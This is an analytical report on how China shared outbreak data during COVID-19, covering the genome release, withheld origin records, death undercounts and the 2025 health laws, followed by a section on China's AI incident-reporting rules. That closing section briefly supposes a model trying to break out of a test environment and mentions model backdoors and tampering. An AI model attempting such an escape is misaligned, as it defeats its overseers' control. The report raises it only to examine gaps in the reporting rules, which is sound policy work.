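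### Local concealment, central caution and uncertainty

Local officials deserve most of the blame for the first days of January. They demanded secrecy from hospitals, punished people who talked and told the public that there were no new infections. Wang Guangfa, who led the second team of national experts to visit Wuhan, later wrote that he had always suspected the disease spread between people. His team found no clear sign of this, although more than half a dozen doctors and nurses had fallen ill by the time it left. After the outbreak, some experts accused Wuhan's officials of hiding cases from them.

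This version suits Beijing, as the story of lying local officials did after SARS, but national bodies also helped keep the figures low. They sent the first two teams of experts, which looked for severe pneumonia among people linked to the market and so missed milder and unlinked cases. They also insisted that laboratories in Beijing sequence samples before a case could count. Wuhan's mayor, Zhou Xianwang, told state media in late January that as a local official he could release information only after receiving authorisation, a rule that China had kept after SARS. But the bulletin of 31 December, which had national approval, came out within a day of the leak, so authorisation did not have to take long.

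Beijing also knew more than the city's false figures might suggest. According to both the white paper and the Oxford University Press timeline, Xi gave instructions on the outbreak at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January, though the government has never published the details. From 14 January at the latest, keeping quiet was the central government's decision alone. Ma's memo made social stability a priority before the national political meetings in March. Daniel Mattingly, a political scientist at Yale, guessed that leaders wanted to wait and see what happened.

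Scientists had good reason to be uncertain in December. The virus was new, and many of the patients did have a link to the market. People without symptoms could also spread the disease, which made it harder to trace than SARS. By January, however, some of the uncertainty came from the reporting rules. Officials had narrowed the case definition and were then relying on the counts it produced. Researchers at the national disease control centre concluded that the virus did not spread easily between people, partly because Wuhan had reported no new cases.

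Uncertainty is also a poor reason for withholding information from experts abroad, because officials can tell them what is uncertain. On 14 January, Ma told provincial officials that human-to-human transmission was possible and that they should prepare for the worst, and he could have told WHO the same thing.

### The delays

| Delay | COVID-19 dates | COVID-19 | H7N9 | SARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
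| Internal delay | 24 December (doctors send a puzzling sample to a laboratory) to 30 December (Gao learns of the outbreak) | 6 days | 24 days | About 36 days |
| Notification delay | 30 December to 3 January (briefing to WHO) | 4 days | 9 days | 22 days (18 on Huang's date) |
| Data delay: patients | 30 December (investigators' report) to 16 January (fuller case list) or after 25 January (detailed data) | 17 days to at least 26 | Not measured | 65 to 69 days |
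| Data delay: genome | 2 January (first full sequence at a government laboratory) to 11 January | 9 days | 2 days | Not measured |

The internal delay was short mainly because of the leak. If the central government knew by 27 December, when the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences received the laboratory's data, the internal delay would be only three days and the notification delay would be seven. Either way, WHO waited ten days for its first official information, compared with 33 for H7N9 and 58 for SARS.

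These figures make China look more open than it was, because they cover only the delay before the first notice. The same method also gives delays for the news that people were infecting each other. Zhang's hospital reported the family to the health commissions on 29 December, Ma acknowledged to provincial officials on 14 January that human-to-human transmission was possible, and Zhong confirmed it publicly on 20 January. The internal delay was therefore up to 16 days and the notification delay was six, although WHO heard on 15 January that limited transmission was possible. Other governments officially learned of the outbreak after ten days and learned that it was contagious after 22.

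## The release of the virus genome, January 2020

China officially released the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 or 12 January 2020, at least nine days after a government laboratory had decoded it in full. It did so within about a day of a scientist in Shanghai publishing a sequence without permission.

The virus's genome is a string of about 30,000 chemical letters, which laboratories exchange as a text file. A laboratory can use the file to find short stretches unique to the virus, order matching pieces of DNA and use them to test patients. A vaccine developer can use it to find the instructions for the protein on the virus's surface and make them synthetically. Neither needs a sample of the virus, which mattered because China had apparently still not given WHO any samples by 28 January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

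### Who had the sequence

At least six Chinese institutions had a full or nearly full sequence by 5 January, and a seventh followed two days later.

| Date | Institution | What it had |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December | Vision Medicals, a company in Guangzhou | Most of the genome |
| 28 December | Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, Beijing | A nearly complete sequence |
| 29 December | BGI, a large genomics company | A sequence about 80% similar to the SARS virus |
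| 2 January | Wuhan Institute of Virology | A full sequence |
| 3 January | National disease control centre | A full sequence |
| 5 January | Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences | A full sequence |
| 5 January | Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory, Shanghai | A full sequence |
| 7 January | Wuhan University | A sequence that matched the Wuhan Institute's |

Much of what is known about the companies comes from *How Early Signs of a SARS-Like Virus Were Spotted, Spread, and Throttled* (2020), an investigation by the Chinese news organisation Caixin. Vision Medicals telephoned a doctor to say that it had found a new coronavirus, rather than sending the hospital its results in the usual way. Its executives later went to Wuhan to discuss the finding. A source at BGI said the company did not know that many people were ill and treated the sample as one commission among many.

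The laboratory result that reached the public was wrong. CapitalBio Medlab, a company in Beijing, reported that a patient had SARS, possibly because it compared the sample with too small a database. Li Wenliang and other doctors shared this report on 30 December. The accurate results stayed with the companies, the hospitals and the authorities.

China's official timelines date the national disease control centre's sequencing of the virus to 7 January. The centre's own experts gave 3 January in a paper in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and internal data support that date, according to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020). The official date makes the delay in releasing the genome look shorter. A joint report by WHO and Chinese experts, reproduced by China Daily (2020), states that China shared the genome "immediately" after identifying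 the virus on 7 January, although four days passed between that date and the release.

### Ren Lili's submission

Ren Lili, a virologist at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, submitted the 28 December sequence to GenBank, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The academy had already received Vision Medicals' data, so both sequences may have come from the same patient.

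Three days later GenBank emailed Ren to ask for missing annotations, the notes that explain the parts of a sequence. Ren did not supply them, and GenBank deleted the entry from its queue on 16 January, the Press Herald reported. The group sent in a corrected version in early February, according to the San Juan Daily Star.

The first submission became publicly known only in January 2024, when Republicans in Congress released a letter from the US health department. It shows that a state institute had almost the whole genome two weeks before the release, which would lengthen the data delay from nine days to 14. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* goes further and presents the submission as proof that nobody can trust China's account of the outbreak.

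But the episode also shows that a scientist at a Chinese state institute sent the sequence to an American database before any known national order forbade it. The order of 3 January came three days after GenBank's email and may explain why Ren did not reply. NIH did not know it had the sequence, as the House Energy and Commerce Committee complained in a later letter. Jesse Bloom, a virologist in Seattle, said that anyone who had read the entry in late December would have strongly suspected a new coronavirus, but apparently nobody looking for one read it.

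### The order of 3 January

Restrictions on the laboratories began in Hubei, Wuhan's province. On 1 January an official at the provincial health commission phoned a genomics company and told it to stop testing samples from Wuhan, destroy those it had and report any future results to the authorities. An employee described the call to Caixin.

Two days later the National Health Commission issued a confidential order to the whole country. An advocacy group obtained a copy by suing the US State Department and published its contents in U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows*. The group used a machine translation, so the exact wording is uncertain, but the main points match those that Caixin and the Associated Press reported after seeing the document:

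- Laboratories that already had samples had to hand them to institutions designated by the government or destroy them on the spot.
- Only designated institutions at provincial level or above could test new samples, and they had to dispose of them afterwards.
- No institution or individual could release information about the disease without authorisation.
- The authorities would step up inspections and punish offenders severely.

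The order did not name the designated institutions, which must have made it hard to obey. The provinces evidently still passed it on, since a notice from Guangdong's health commission cites what appears to be the same document.

Liu Dengfeng, an official at the National Health Commission, defended the order in May 2020. In Xinhua's *China's sharing coronavirus strains with international community active and open* (2020), Liu said the order was based on the infectious disease law and other regulations and was meant to stop an unknown virus from escaping laboratories. The commission had provisionally put the virus in Class II, "highly pathogenic", according to the Washington Examiner's *China admits to destroying early virus samples sought by Pompeo* (2020).

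The rules on samples had a sound legal basis. Under the State Council's regulations on laboratory biosafety, even a high-security laboratory needs approval before it experiments on a microbe known or suspected to be highly pathogenic. If a laboratory experiments without approval, local authorities must stop the work and make sure that it destroys its samples or sends them to an approved collection. The danger of a leak was also real, because SARS had escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004.

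Biosafety is a weaker reason for stopping the genomics companies, because they were extracting genetic material from patients' samples, which is less dangerous than growing live virus. A guide that the National Health Commission issued on 23 January required a level 3 laboratory, the second-highest grade, for growing the virus, but allowed level 2 laboratories to extract genetic material if staff wore stronger protection. However, the commission knew less about the virus on 3 January and had some reason to be stricter then.

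That reason does not justify the ban on publication, because a genome sequence cannot infect anyone. A skilled laboratory can sometimes rebuild a virus from its sequence, but Liu did not mention that risk. The ban makes more sense if the commission was using its authority over the release of announcements and stretched it to cover scientific data, though a genome sequence is not obviously an announcement.

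Rivalry between scientists may also have played a part. Several people told the Associated Press that researchers at the national disease control centre, which had long promoted staff for papers in prestigious journals, wanted to publish first. The centre's experts also said they did not trust the Wuhan Institute's sequence and had to verify it before the institute could publish. Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have been rivals of the people they described. Commission officials gave a different reason, saying they had asked four government laboratories to work in parallel to ensure accurate and consistent results.

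### Zhang Yongzhen and Edward Holmes

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist at Fudan University in Shanghai, received samples from Wuhan Central Hospital on the day of the order. His team had the full sequence by 5 January and submitted it to GenBank, the American database, where it waited for review. GenBank then held two versions of the genome that the public could not see.

On the same day, Zhang's team told the National Health Commission that the virus resembled SARS and probably spread through the respiratory tract, and recommended precautions in public places. The national disease control centre raised its emergency level on 6 January but did not tell the public. On 7 January the team sent a paper to the journal *Nature*.

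Outside pressure was growing by then. On 8 January *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese scientists had found a new coronavirus, and state media confirmed it the next day. Beijing also told Hong Kong that day that a mainland laboratory had the whole genome, according to *CHP provides update on latest progress on cluster of pneumonia cases*, from the city's Centre for Health Protection. *Pressure builds on China to share info on new coronavirus* (Schnirring, 2020) reported that scientists were soon calling for the data on Twitter. According to a question-and-answer article carried by ProMED (2020) on 10 January, Chinese teams had complete sequences from about ten patients and the virus was "not close to SARS", but foreign scientists had no way to check this.

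At 9:08 a.m. Beijing time on 11 January, Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney who worked with Zhang, announced on Twitter that he had posted the sequence on Virological.org, a site where researchers exchange early data. The post, *Novel 2019 coronavirus genome* (Holmes, 2020), lists an institute of the national disease control centre among the collaborators, so people inside the official system had contributed to the work. A person close to the team told a Hong Kong newspaper that the aim was to have test kits ready before the Lunar New Year travel season. The team had also seen no obvious move by the authorities to warn the public.

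Three people told the Associated Press that officials at the national disease control centre were angry. The centre, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences then worked overnight to check their sequences, gather patient data and get the National Health Commission's approval. They published the sequences on 12 January on GISAID, the database China had used for H7N9. The Congressional Research Service dates this release to late on 11 January, when WHO announced that it had received sequences from China.

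The overnight rush suggests that no official release was ready when Holmes posted, but it doesn't show how much longer the world would have waited for one. A release may have been close, since the heads of the commission and the disease control centre had both telephoned WHO's Director-General on 10 January, and China says it gave WHO the ingredients for a test that day.

### The closure of Zhang's laboratory

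Sources disagree about when the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese laboratory that first shared coronavirus genome with world ordered to close* reported in February 2020 that Shanghai's health commission ordered the closure on 12 January for "rectification". A source at the centre that housed the laboratory said the commission gave no specific reason. The Associated Press also dated the closure to 12 January at first, but four years later its investigation *How the search for the origins of COVID-19 turned politically poisonous* changed the date to 6 January. The investigation reported that China's top health official ordered the closure a day after Zhang's warning, and that officials barred researchers from working with Zhang.

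The likely motive for the closure depends on its date. A closure on 12 January looks like punishment for publishing, although the newspaper said the connection was unclear. If the closure came on 6 January, it cannot have been punishment for publishing, and Zhang published while already in trouble. The later investigation drew on internal documents and an email from Zhang, but the newspaper had a source in the building at the time. Both dates could be right if Beijing first stopped the work and Shanghai later issued a formal order.

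The closure may also have had a technical reason. The laboratory had level 3 status and passed its annual inspection on 5 January, but it did not get permission to study the new coronavirus until 24 January, so its earlier work on the samples may technically have broken the rules. That could have been the real reason for the closure or an excuse.

In April 2024 Zhang protested publicly after the centre evicted his team from its laboratory, the latest of several setbacks and demotions since he released the genome, according to the Associated Press (2024). The centre said it was renovating for safety reasons and had offered other space, which Zhang denied. He later regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*.

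### What the sequence made possible abroad

Thai airport staff stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan on 8 January, and by the next day Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a scientist at Chulalongkorn University, had part of the virus's sequence. She searched for a match on 10 January and found none, because China had not published a sequence. Holmes posted Zhang's sequence on 11 January. The Thai sequence matched it exactly, and Thailand informed WHO that day.

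On 13 January, WHO published the first test protocol, which Christian Drosten's group at the Charité hospital in Berlin had developed without a sample from a patient with the new disease. The group had guessed from social media reports that the virus was related to SARS and had drafted several tests in advance, then used the published sequence to choose among them. The same day, the American company Moderna and NIH settled the genetic sequence for their vaccine. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

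An earlier release could have brought these steps forward by at most the length of the delay, and by less in Berlin, where work had begun without the sequence. Most of the time it took to produce a vaccine was spent on trials and manufacturing, which an earlier release would not have shortened. But a test in the first days of January would have helped doctors recognise cases while the outbreak was small. According to the Associated Press, about 600 people caught the virus in the week after the government laboratories had the full sequence, roughly tripling the total. Bloom thought that two weeks would have made "a tangible difference in quite a few people's lives".

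### What WHO said in public and in private

WHO gave no hint in public of a dispute over data. On 9 January WHO (2020) called the quick identification of the virus "a notable achievement". On 12 January it said it was reassured by the quality of China's investigations and by China's commitment to share information regularly. Tedros, WHO's Director-General, later said Beijing had set a new standard for outbreak response.

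In the recordings the Associated Press obtained, Maria Van Kerkhove, a WHO epidemiologist, said the agency had "very minimal information" and could not plan properly. Tom Grein, who managed WHO's response to acute events, said *The Wall Street Journal*'s scoop had made the agency look "doubly, incredibly stupid". Ryan, the head of emergencies, feared a repeat of SARS and wanted to put more pressure on China. He said that without the sequence, other countries would have to "reinvent the wheel".

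The praise was partly sincere and partly meant to keep China talking. Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, thought a confrontation might have left WHO with no information. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health professor in Sydney, thought Tedros had gone too far and damaged WHO's credibility. There is no sign that the praise sped up the genome's release, and it later helped China argue that it had never withheld anything.

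### Many laboratories, one permission

Adding laboratories made the sequencing faster and more reliable but did not speed up the release, because each laboratory needed approval from the same commission. A laboratory that published alone would bear the whole penalty for a release that benefited everyone else. The companies had particular reason to obey because their business depended on hospitals and regulators. Zhang's team was better placed than most to publish without approval, since it had already sent its sequence to GenBank and had a partner in Australia who could post it. Once the sequence was public, the official laboratories had only their share of the credit left to protect.

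Edward Gu of Zhejiang University and Li Lantian of Northwestern University argued in March 2020 that the public would have learned of the danger much earlier if virologists had had more autonomy. Yang (2026), in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?*, puts more weight on how the authorities interpreted the evidence. Yang writes that by New Year's Eve they had access to sequences from laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing, but saw the outbreak too narrowly, as a problem of animals in a market.

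These explanations are connected. Some researchers at the national disease control centre mistook an unusual protein on the virus for a sign that it did not spread easily between people, and publishing the genome would have let others correct them. Li Yize, a coronavirus specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, said the centre's sequencing team lacked molecular specialists and did not consult outsiders. Li recalled suspecting that the virus was infectious as soon as he saw a leaked sequencing report, though that is easier to say in hindsight.

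### Was two weeks fast?

Some scientists think the wait was reasonable. Peter Daszak, whose organisation EcoHealth Alliance had passed American research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, argued that a wrong announcement does more harm than a late one. China's experience supports his argument, including the chlamydia mistake of 2003 and the alarm over CapitalBio's false result. How the wait compares with those in earlier outbreaks depends on the date from which it is counted.

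| Interval | SARS | H7N9 | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From early patient samples to a public genome | At least 60 days (11 February to 12 April 2003) | 33 days (26 February to 31 March 2013) | 18 days (24 December to 11 January) |
| From the first full sequence to its release | About a day | 2 days | 9 days (14 from Ren's nearly complete sequence) |

Measured from the first samples, the genome of the new coronavirus was published faster than either of the others, thanks to the laboratories. In 2003 the delay came from the sequencing itself, and a laboratory in Vancouver put the first SARS genome online almost as soon as it was finished. In January 2020 several laboratories already had the sequence but were not allowed to publish it.

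The need for accuracy can justify only part of the nine-day delay. Four laboratories had full sequences by 5 January, and by 7 January Wuhan University's sequence matched the Wuhan Institute's, so officials could have compared the two and published that day. They could also have sent WHO a provisional sequence in confidence before then. Releasing the H7N9 genome was easier because a flu network already existed, but that case shows that the national disease control centre could release a new virus's genome quickly when the government let it.

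## COVID-19 data and Chinese health law after January 2020

By mid-January 2020, WHO had official notice of the outbreak and any laboratory could download the virus's genome. Over the next five years, China withheld much of the data that might show how the outbreak began, and during its largest wave of infections it reported far fewer deaths than occurred. Yet when WHO formally asked about pneumonia in children in November 2023, China answered in about a day. China's willingness to share information seems to have depended mainly on what the information would reveal.

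### Permission to study the origin

By the spring of 2020 the Chinese government had put research on the virus's origin under central control. According to the Associated Press, Xi ordered new controls on virus research around the beginning of March, and a leaked propaganda directive barred the media from reporting on the origin without permission. In April, CNN found notices on two Chinese universities' websites saying that scientists needed clearance from a task force under the State Council before submitting a paper on the origin to a journal. Other papers on COVID-19 needed only the approval of the university's academic committee. The universities soon deleted the notices.

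The new rule applied to only one question, whereas the health commission's order of 3 January had covered all information about the disease. The obvious reason for singling out that question was that the answer might bring blame.

It is unclear whether the rule affected a set of early sequences stored in the United States. Researchers at Wuhan University deposited them in an NIH archive in March 2020 and asked NIH to remove them that June, saying they had updated the data and were moving it to another database. Bloom, the Seattle virologist, noticed they were missing a year later, found copies of the files in cloud storage and rebuilt 13 partial sequences. He saw no good scientific reason for the deletion. The deletion made the sequences harder to find but not secret, because the researchers had already published the main mutations in a journal article. Nobody has produced an order to withdraw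 the data.

### What foreign investigators could not see

In January and February 2021, 17 foreign and 17 Chinese experts spent 28 days in Wuhan on a joint study of the virus's origin. Chinese officials told them of 174 people who had fallen ill in December 2019. The foreign experts wanted the individual records, which would show what investigators had asked each patient about markets, travel and contacts. Dominic Dwyer, an Australian member of the team, said the team received only summaries. Tedros said the experts had described "difficulties they encountered in accessing raw data", as McGregor reported in *WHO says its own report on COVID origin is inadequate* (2021).

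Liang Wannian, who led the Chinese side, replied that Chinese law barred the visitors from copying some of the data or taking them out of the country, but that both sides had analysed them together. Privacy is a fair reason to withhold named medical files, but a weaker one to withhold anonymous records, which investigators routinely use in outbreaks.

The records would have let the foreign experts check how their hosts had looked for early cases. Chinese reviewers searched 76,253 medical files for COVID-19 cases earlier than the first known patients. Their criteria included particular changes on lung scans, so the search would have missed mild cases, according to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The joint team agreed on the need to repeat the search. China's State Council Information Office says Chinese scientists reanalysed the records and found no unusual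 clusters of illness, but outsiders have not seen the raw data.

Raw data made a large difference at the Huanan market. From January 2020, Chinese investigators collected 923 swabs from its stalls, drains and equipment, along with 457 animal samples. Just over 70 of the swabs tested positive, but none of the animal samples did. Chinese officials concluded that infected people had probably contaminated the market.

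In early 2023, researchers at China's disease control centre posted genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market in Wuhan on GISAID, a database for sharing virus sequences. Foreign scientists downloaded the files and found that some swabs that carried the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, a species that can catch it. The Chinese researchers then withdrew the files. The centre released the data again when it published its paper that spring, about three years after the first swabs were taken. A former official told the Associated Press that the centre's head of viral disease had to retire over the release.

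WHO's advisory group on origins considers the foreign scientists' finding the most compelling evidence of a possible jump from animals to people, though it does not prove that any animal at the market had the virus. The finding also contradicts what the 2021 mission heard. According to the Associated Press, Liang arranged for market workers to tell the visitors that nobody had sold live wildlife there, and cut recent photographs of wildlife from the final report. A survey published later listed 38 species, including raccoon dogs, sold live in Wuhan between May 2017 and November 2019.

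### The requests of June 2025 and China's reply

WHO set up the advisory group, a panel of 27 scientists, in 2021. In June 2025 the group listed what WHO had asked China for.

| Request | Outcome by June 2025 |
|---|---|
| 508 virus sequences from patients in January and February 2020 | In a Chinese database, but not released |
| Sources, species and numbers of animals sold at Wuhan's markets | Not provided |
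| Test results from the farms that supplied the markets | Not provided |
| Staff health records, biosafety records and audits from two Wuhan laboratories | Not provided; one laboratory gave verbal assurances |

The sequences are the clearest case of withholding, because the files exist and researchers had already uploaded them. Some of the other information may never have existed. Chinese law banned the sale of wildlife at such markets, so traders had good reason not to keep records. When investigators reached the market on 1 January 2020, the animals were gone.

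The panel thought that the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident without the laboratories' records. It had seen speculation about such an accident but no evidence of one. The panel was divided. One member resigned, and three others, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked to have their names left off the report.

China's National Health Commission responded three days later in *China National Health Commission does not Approve Part of the SAGO’s “Independent Assessment”* (2025). It called some of the requests "groundless", blamed manipulation by certain countries and individuals, and repeated the white paper's claim that China had shared its data "without reservation". That claim is hard to reconcile with the 508 sequences held in a Chinese database. But China had shared a good deal. Its scientists gave several presentations to the panel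 and carried out one study that the 2021 mission had recommended, testing blood donated in Wuhan. Tedros acknowledged that China had provided some of what WHO wanted, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

China's State Council Information Office declared in April 2025 that the study of the virus's origin in China "has ended". A year earlier, the health commission had told the Associated Press that China had not stopped looking. Chinese officials now want the next phase to take place mainly in the United States, and point to American blood samples from December 2019 that contained antibodies to the virus. WHO's panel notes that no other laboratory has confirmed such early findings from outside China.

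The United States and Germany also withheld information from WHO, which asked for the material behind their official reports on the origin of COVID-19 and did not get it. Germany replied that its report was still in preparation. Both governments withheld their analysis of an outbreak in another country, whereas China had the patients, the market and the laboratories.

### Deaths in the winter of 2022

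China lifted most of its COVID-19 controls on 7 December 2022, and the virus spread through the country within weeks. Over the following month officials reported only a few dozen deaths. They counted only deaths from pneumonia or respiratory failure caused by the virus, which excluded infected patients who died of a heart attack. On 25 December the National Health Commission stopped publishing daily case figures. Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, said in early January that the definition of a COVID-19 death was too narrow.

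On 14 January 2023 the commission announced 59,938 hospital deaths related to COVID-19 since 8 December, of which 5,503 were from respiratory failure. The total excluded deaths at home. Hong Xiao and colleagues later estimated in *JAMA Network Open* that there were about 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over in December and January. They based the estimate on university obituaries and internet searches, and its range was wide, from 0.71 million to 4.43 million. The low end is almost 12 times the official hospital figure.

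Some of the gap came from confusion, since mass testing had stopped, hospitals were overwhelmed, and other countries have also disagreed about whom to count. But the government could have said that it lacked good figures. The narrow definition, like the case rules of January 2020, kept the official figures low. It did not protect travel, because the United States and several other countries cited the lack of data when they began to require tests from passengers arriving from China.

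### Childhood pneumonia in November 2023

Chinese health officials told a press conference on 13 November 2023 that respiratory illness was increasing, and attributed the rise to known germs and the end of COVID-19 restrictions. Eight days later, ProMED and news outlets reported clusters of undiagnosed pneumonia among children in northern China. Television footage showed a hospital lobby full of children on drips, and some parents accused the government of a cover-up.

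On 22 November WHO formally requested laboratory results and patient details under the International Health Regulations and announced the request publicly (WHO, 2023). The next day it held a teleconference with China's disease control centre and Beijing Children's Hospital and said it had received the data, according to the Irish Examiner's *No unusual diseases, says China after WHO highlights rise in respiratory illness* (2023). The Hindu (2023) reported that Beijing made no public comment that day.

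The Chinese experts said they had found no new pathogen. Pneumonia caused by a common bacterium, *Mycoplasma pneumoniae*, had been increasing since May, and influenza and other familiar viruses had followed. Van Kerkhove of WHO agreed that most countries had gone through the same thing a year or two earlier, after their own lockdowns. WHO still described the information as limited, according to CIDRAP's *Pneumonia outbreak in Chinese kids linked to known pathogens*.

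China met the 24-hour limit for answering WHO, or came very close. It already had the information because it had stepped up its surveillance of respiratory disease in mid-October. The news was also good, nobody had to admit a mistake, and silence would have encouraged rumours of another outbreak like Wuhan's. The episode shows that the channel to WHO works when Beijing wants to use it, but it is little evidence of how quickly China would pass on bad or embarrassing news.

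### Did foreign blame reduce sharing?

Chinese officials say the United States turned the search for the virus's origin into a political weapon. Some foreign scientists partly agree. Mark Woolhouse, an outbreak expert at the University of Edinburgh, told the Associated Press that it was "disturbing how quickly the search" became political.

Foreign blame cannot explain how the secrecy began. The health commission banned unauthorised publication on 3 January 2020, when hardly anyone abroad had heard of the outbreak. WHO staff who visited Wuhan on 20 January could not see the market and got no answers to their questions about the origin. By the Chinese government's own account, the American president began to speak of a "Chinese virus" on 17 March, which was after Xi's new controls on research. In those weeks, officials were more afraid of their superiors than of foreign blame. Beijing had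 opened investigations into senior health officials and encouraged staff to report colleagues who had mishandled the outbreak.

Blame from abroad probably hardened the policy later. In 2021 Tedros said it was premature to rule out a laboratory leak, and China told WHO to conduct any future origin missions elsewhere. Chinese authorities investigated Gao, the former head of the disease control centre, after President Joe Biden ordered a review of the evidence, and again after Gao gave interviews on the subject. A former official at the centre explained the worry: "what if it turns out to be from China?" Governments elsewhere in Asia have also pressed scientists not to look for the virus, fearing it would be found inside their borders.

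The lawsuits are a less convincing explanation for the missing data. A federal court in Missouri ordered China to pay the state $24.49 billion in March 2025, but most of the data had been missing for five years by then. According to China's National Health Commission (2025), the court accused China of hoarding medical supplies, which early virus sequences would do little to prove or disprove. China took no part in the case and refuses to pay. The commission gives the judgment as one reason for the April 2025 white paper, but the white paper mostly defended China's record and attacked America's.

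The events of 2022 and 2023 also count against foreign blame as a general explanation. The origin of the virus had no bearing on deaths in December 2022, and the government more likely undercounted them to protect its decision to lift controls so suddenly. In November 2023, China answered WHO even though relations with Washington were still poor. Similarly, WHO publicly complained about China during SARS in 2003, but Chinese and foreign scientists later worked together to trace that virus to bats. The comparison with SARS is loose, because China had different leaders then and no foreign government was demanding billions of dollars. Foreign blame probably made China less willing to share data on the origin of COVID-19 from 2021 onwards, but had little effect on its other disclosures.

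### The health laws of 2025

China has been more willing to admit faults in its domestic reporting. Wang Hesheng, the head of the national disease control administration, told legislators in October 2023 that COVID-19 had exposed shortcomings in monitoring and early warning. The legislature passed a revised infectious disease law on 30 April 2025, the same day the government published its white paper. The law took effect on 1 September and is meant to speed up reporting, according to Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025). A separate law on public health emergencies followed on 12 September.

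Under the emergency law, hospitals and their on-duty staff have two hours to report an actual or potential emergency through the direct reporting system. Anyone else who learns of one should immediately tell the local authorities or a disease control agency, according to Xinhua's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). The two-hour limit dates from the reforms after SARS. The new law matters more because it covers potential emergencies and places the duty on staff as well as hospitals. Article 2 includes group illnesses of unknown cause, so a doctor does not need a diagnosis before reporting.

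On paper, a doctor can therefore bypass the mayor and the city health commission, as was already true in Wuhan in 2019. The revised infectious disease law also forbids anyone to interfere with a report, but this helps only if a junior doctor is willing to invoke it against the people who decide on promotions. China Daily's *Draft law seeks to strengthen public health emergency response* (2025) reports that a late draft of the emergency law directed staff to telephone or fax their local disease control centre when the system is down, which would return the report to local control.

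People who report outbreaks early have more protection than they did in 2019. The infectious disease law rewards prompt reports and exempts people from legal liability if investigators later rule out an outbreak. This would help a doctor like Zhang Jixian, who used official channels, but probably not one like Li Wenliang, because neither law gives doctors a general right to warn colleagues or the press.

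Trial rules from July 2025 also give local bodies some room to warn the public. Disease control centres at every level may issue "health risk" notices, including about diseases of unknown cause. For a formal warning, the disease control department has to make a proposal through the health department, and the government at the same level decides. A mayor would now find it harder to claim, as Wuhan's did, that the law made him wait for Beijing. But the mayor's own government would make the decision, and it may have the most to lose from a warning.

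These reforms are meant to reduce reporting delays inside China. A hospital that reports within two hours informs only the Chinese government. The national government is still responsible for notifying WHO under the International Health Regulations, and a doctor who sent the same report to a foreign colleague would still risk violating the State Secrets Law. Faster domestic reporting also doesn't oblige anyone to release patient records or virus sequences, which most of the disputes since January 2020 have been about.

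## China's rules for reporting AI incidents

A Chinese AI company that has a serious incident normally has four hours to tell the provincial internet regulator, which then has one hour to tell Beijing if the incident is grave enough. No published rule sets a deadline for telling a foreign government. Caixin reported that China still had no national AI law in early November 2026. The reporting duties therefore come from general rules on cybersecurity and emergencies, with some guidance written for AI.

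*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) quotes Xi as telling a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". By November 2025, the authorities had issued an emergency guide for generative AI, updated their AI safety framework and put new incident reporting rules into force.

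The theft of a leading model's weights is a good test of these rules. Suppose the developer is a private company in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, and an engineer discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on a Monday.

### Does the theft count as an incident?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the reporting rules in force since 1 November 2025. They bind anyone who builds or runs a network in China or provides services through one, which covers practically every AI company. In a published Q&A, the CAC defined an incident as harm to networks, information systems, or their data and applications that also hurts the country, society or the economy. The cause can be an attack, human action, or a defect in software or hardware. The theft probably qualifies, and so would a faulty model that wiped a customer's servers.

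Other AI dangers fit this definition badly. A chatbot could help someone make a pathogen without damaging any network, and a model could try to break out of a test environment and fail, causing no harm. It is unclear whether the company would have to report either incident. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they may never learn how people use them.

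The emergency guide, which China's cybersecurity standards committee (TC260) adopted in September 2025, covers more of these cases. It has ten categories of incident, including harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Zhang and colleagues also list model tampering and backdoors. Under the guide, providers should report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately and less serious ones routinely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*.

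But the guide is not law, and it was written to implement the 2023 measures on generative AI, which exempt companies and research institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. An accident with an unreleased model therefore falls outside the 2023 measures and probably outside the guide too. The general cybersecurity rules would still apply, but only if the accident damaged a system or its data.

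### The company grades its own incident

Companies must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels, and they grade the incidents themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown lists some of the thresholds in *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025), and an incident needs to meet only one of them.

| Level | Critical infrastructure stops for | People whose data is lost | Direct loss |
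|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively major | 10 minutes | Over 1 million | Over 5 million yuan (about $700,000) |
| Major | 1 hour | Over 10 million | Over 20 million yuan |
| Particularly major | 6 hours | Over 100 million | Over 100 million yuan |

These numerical thresholds suit a power cut or a leaked customer database better than the theft of a model's weights. Copying the weights interrupts no service and exposes no personal data. The company still has its model, so it could argue that it has lost no money, even if training cost far more than 100 million yuan. The theft of "important data" makes an incident at least relatively major, and the theft of "core data" makes it at least major, but it is unclear whether a model's weights belong in either category. A serious threat to national security also counts. Under these criteria, a manager could defend almost any grade for the theft.

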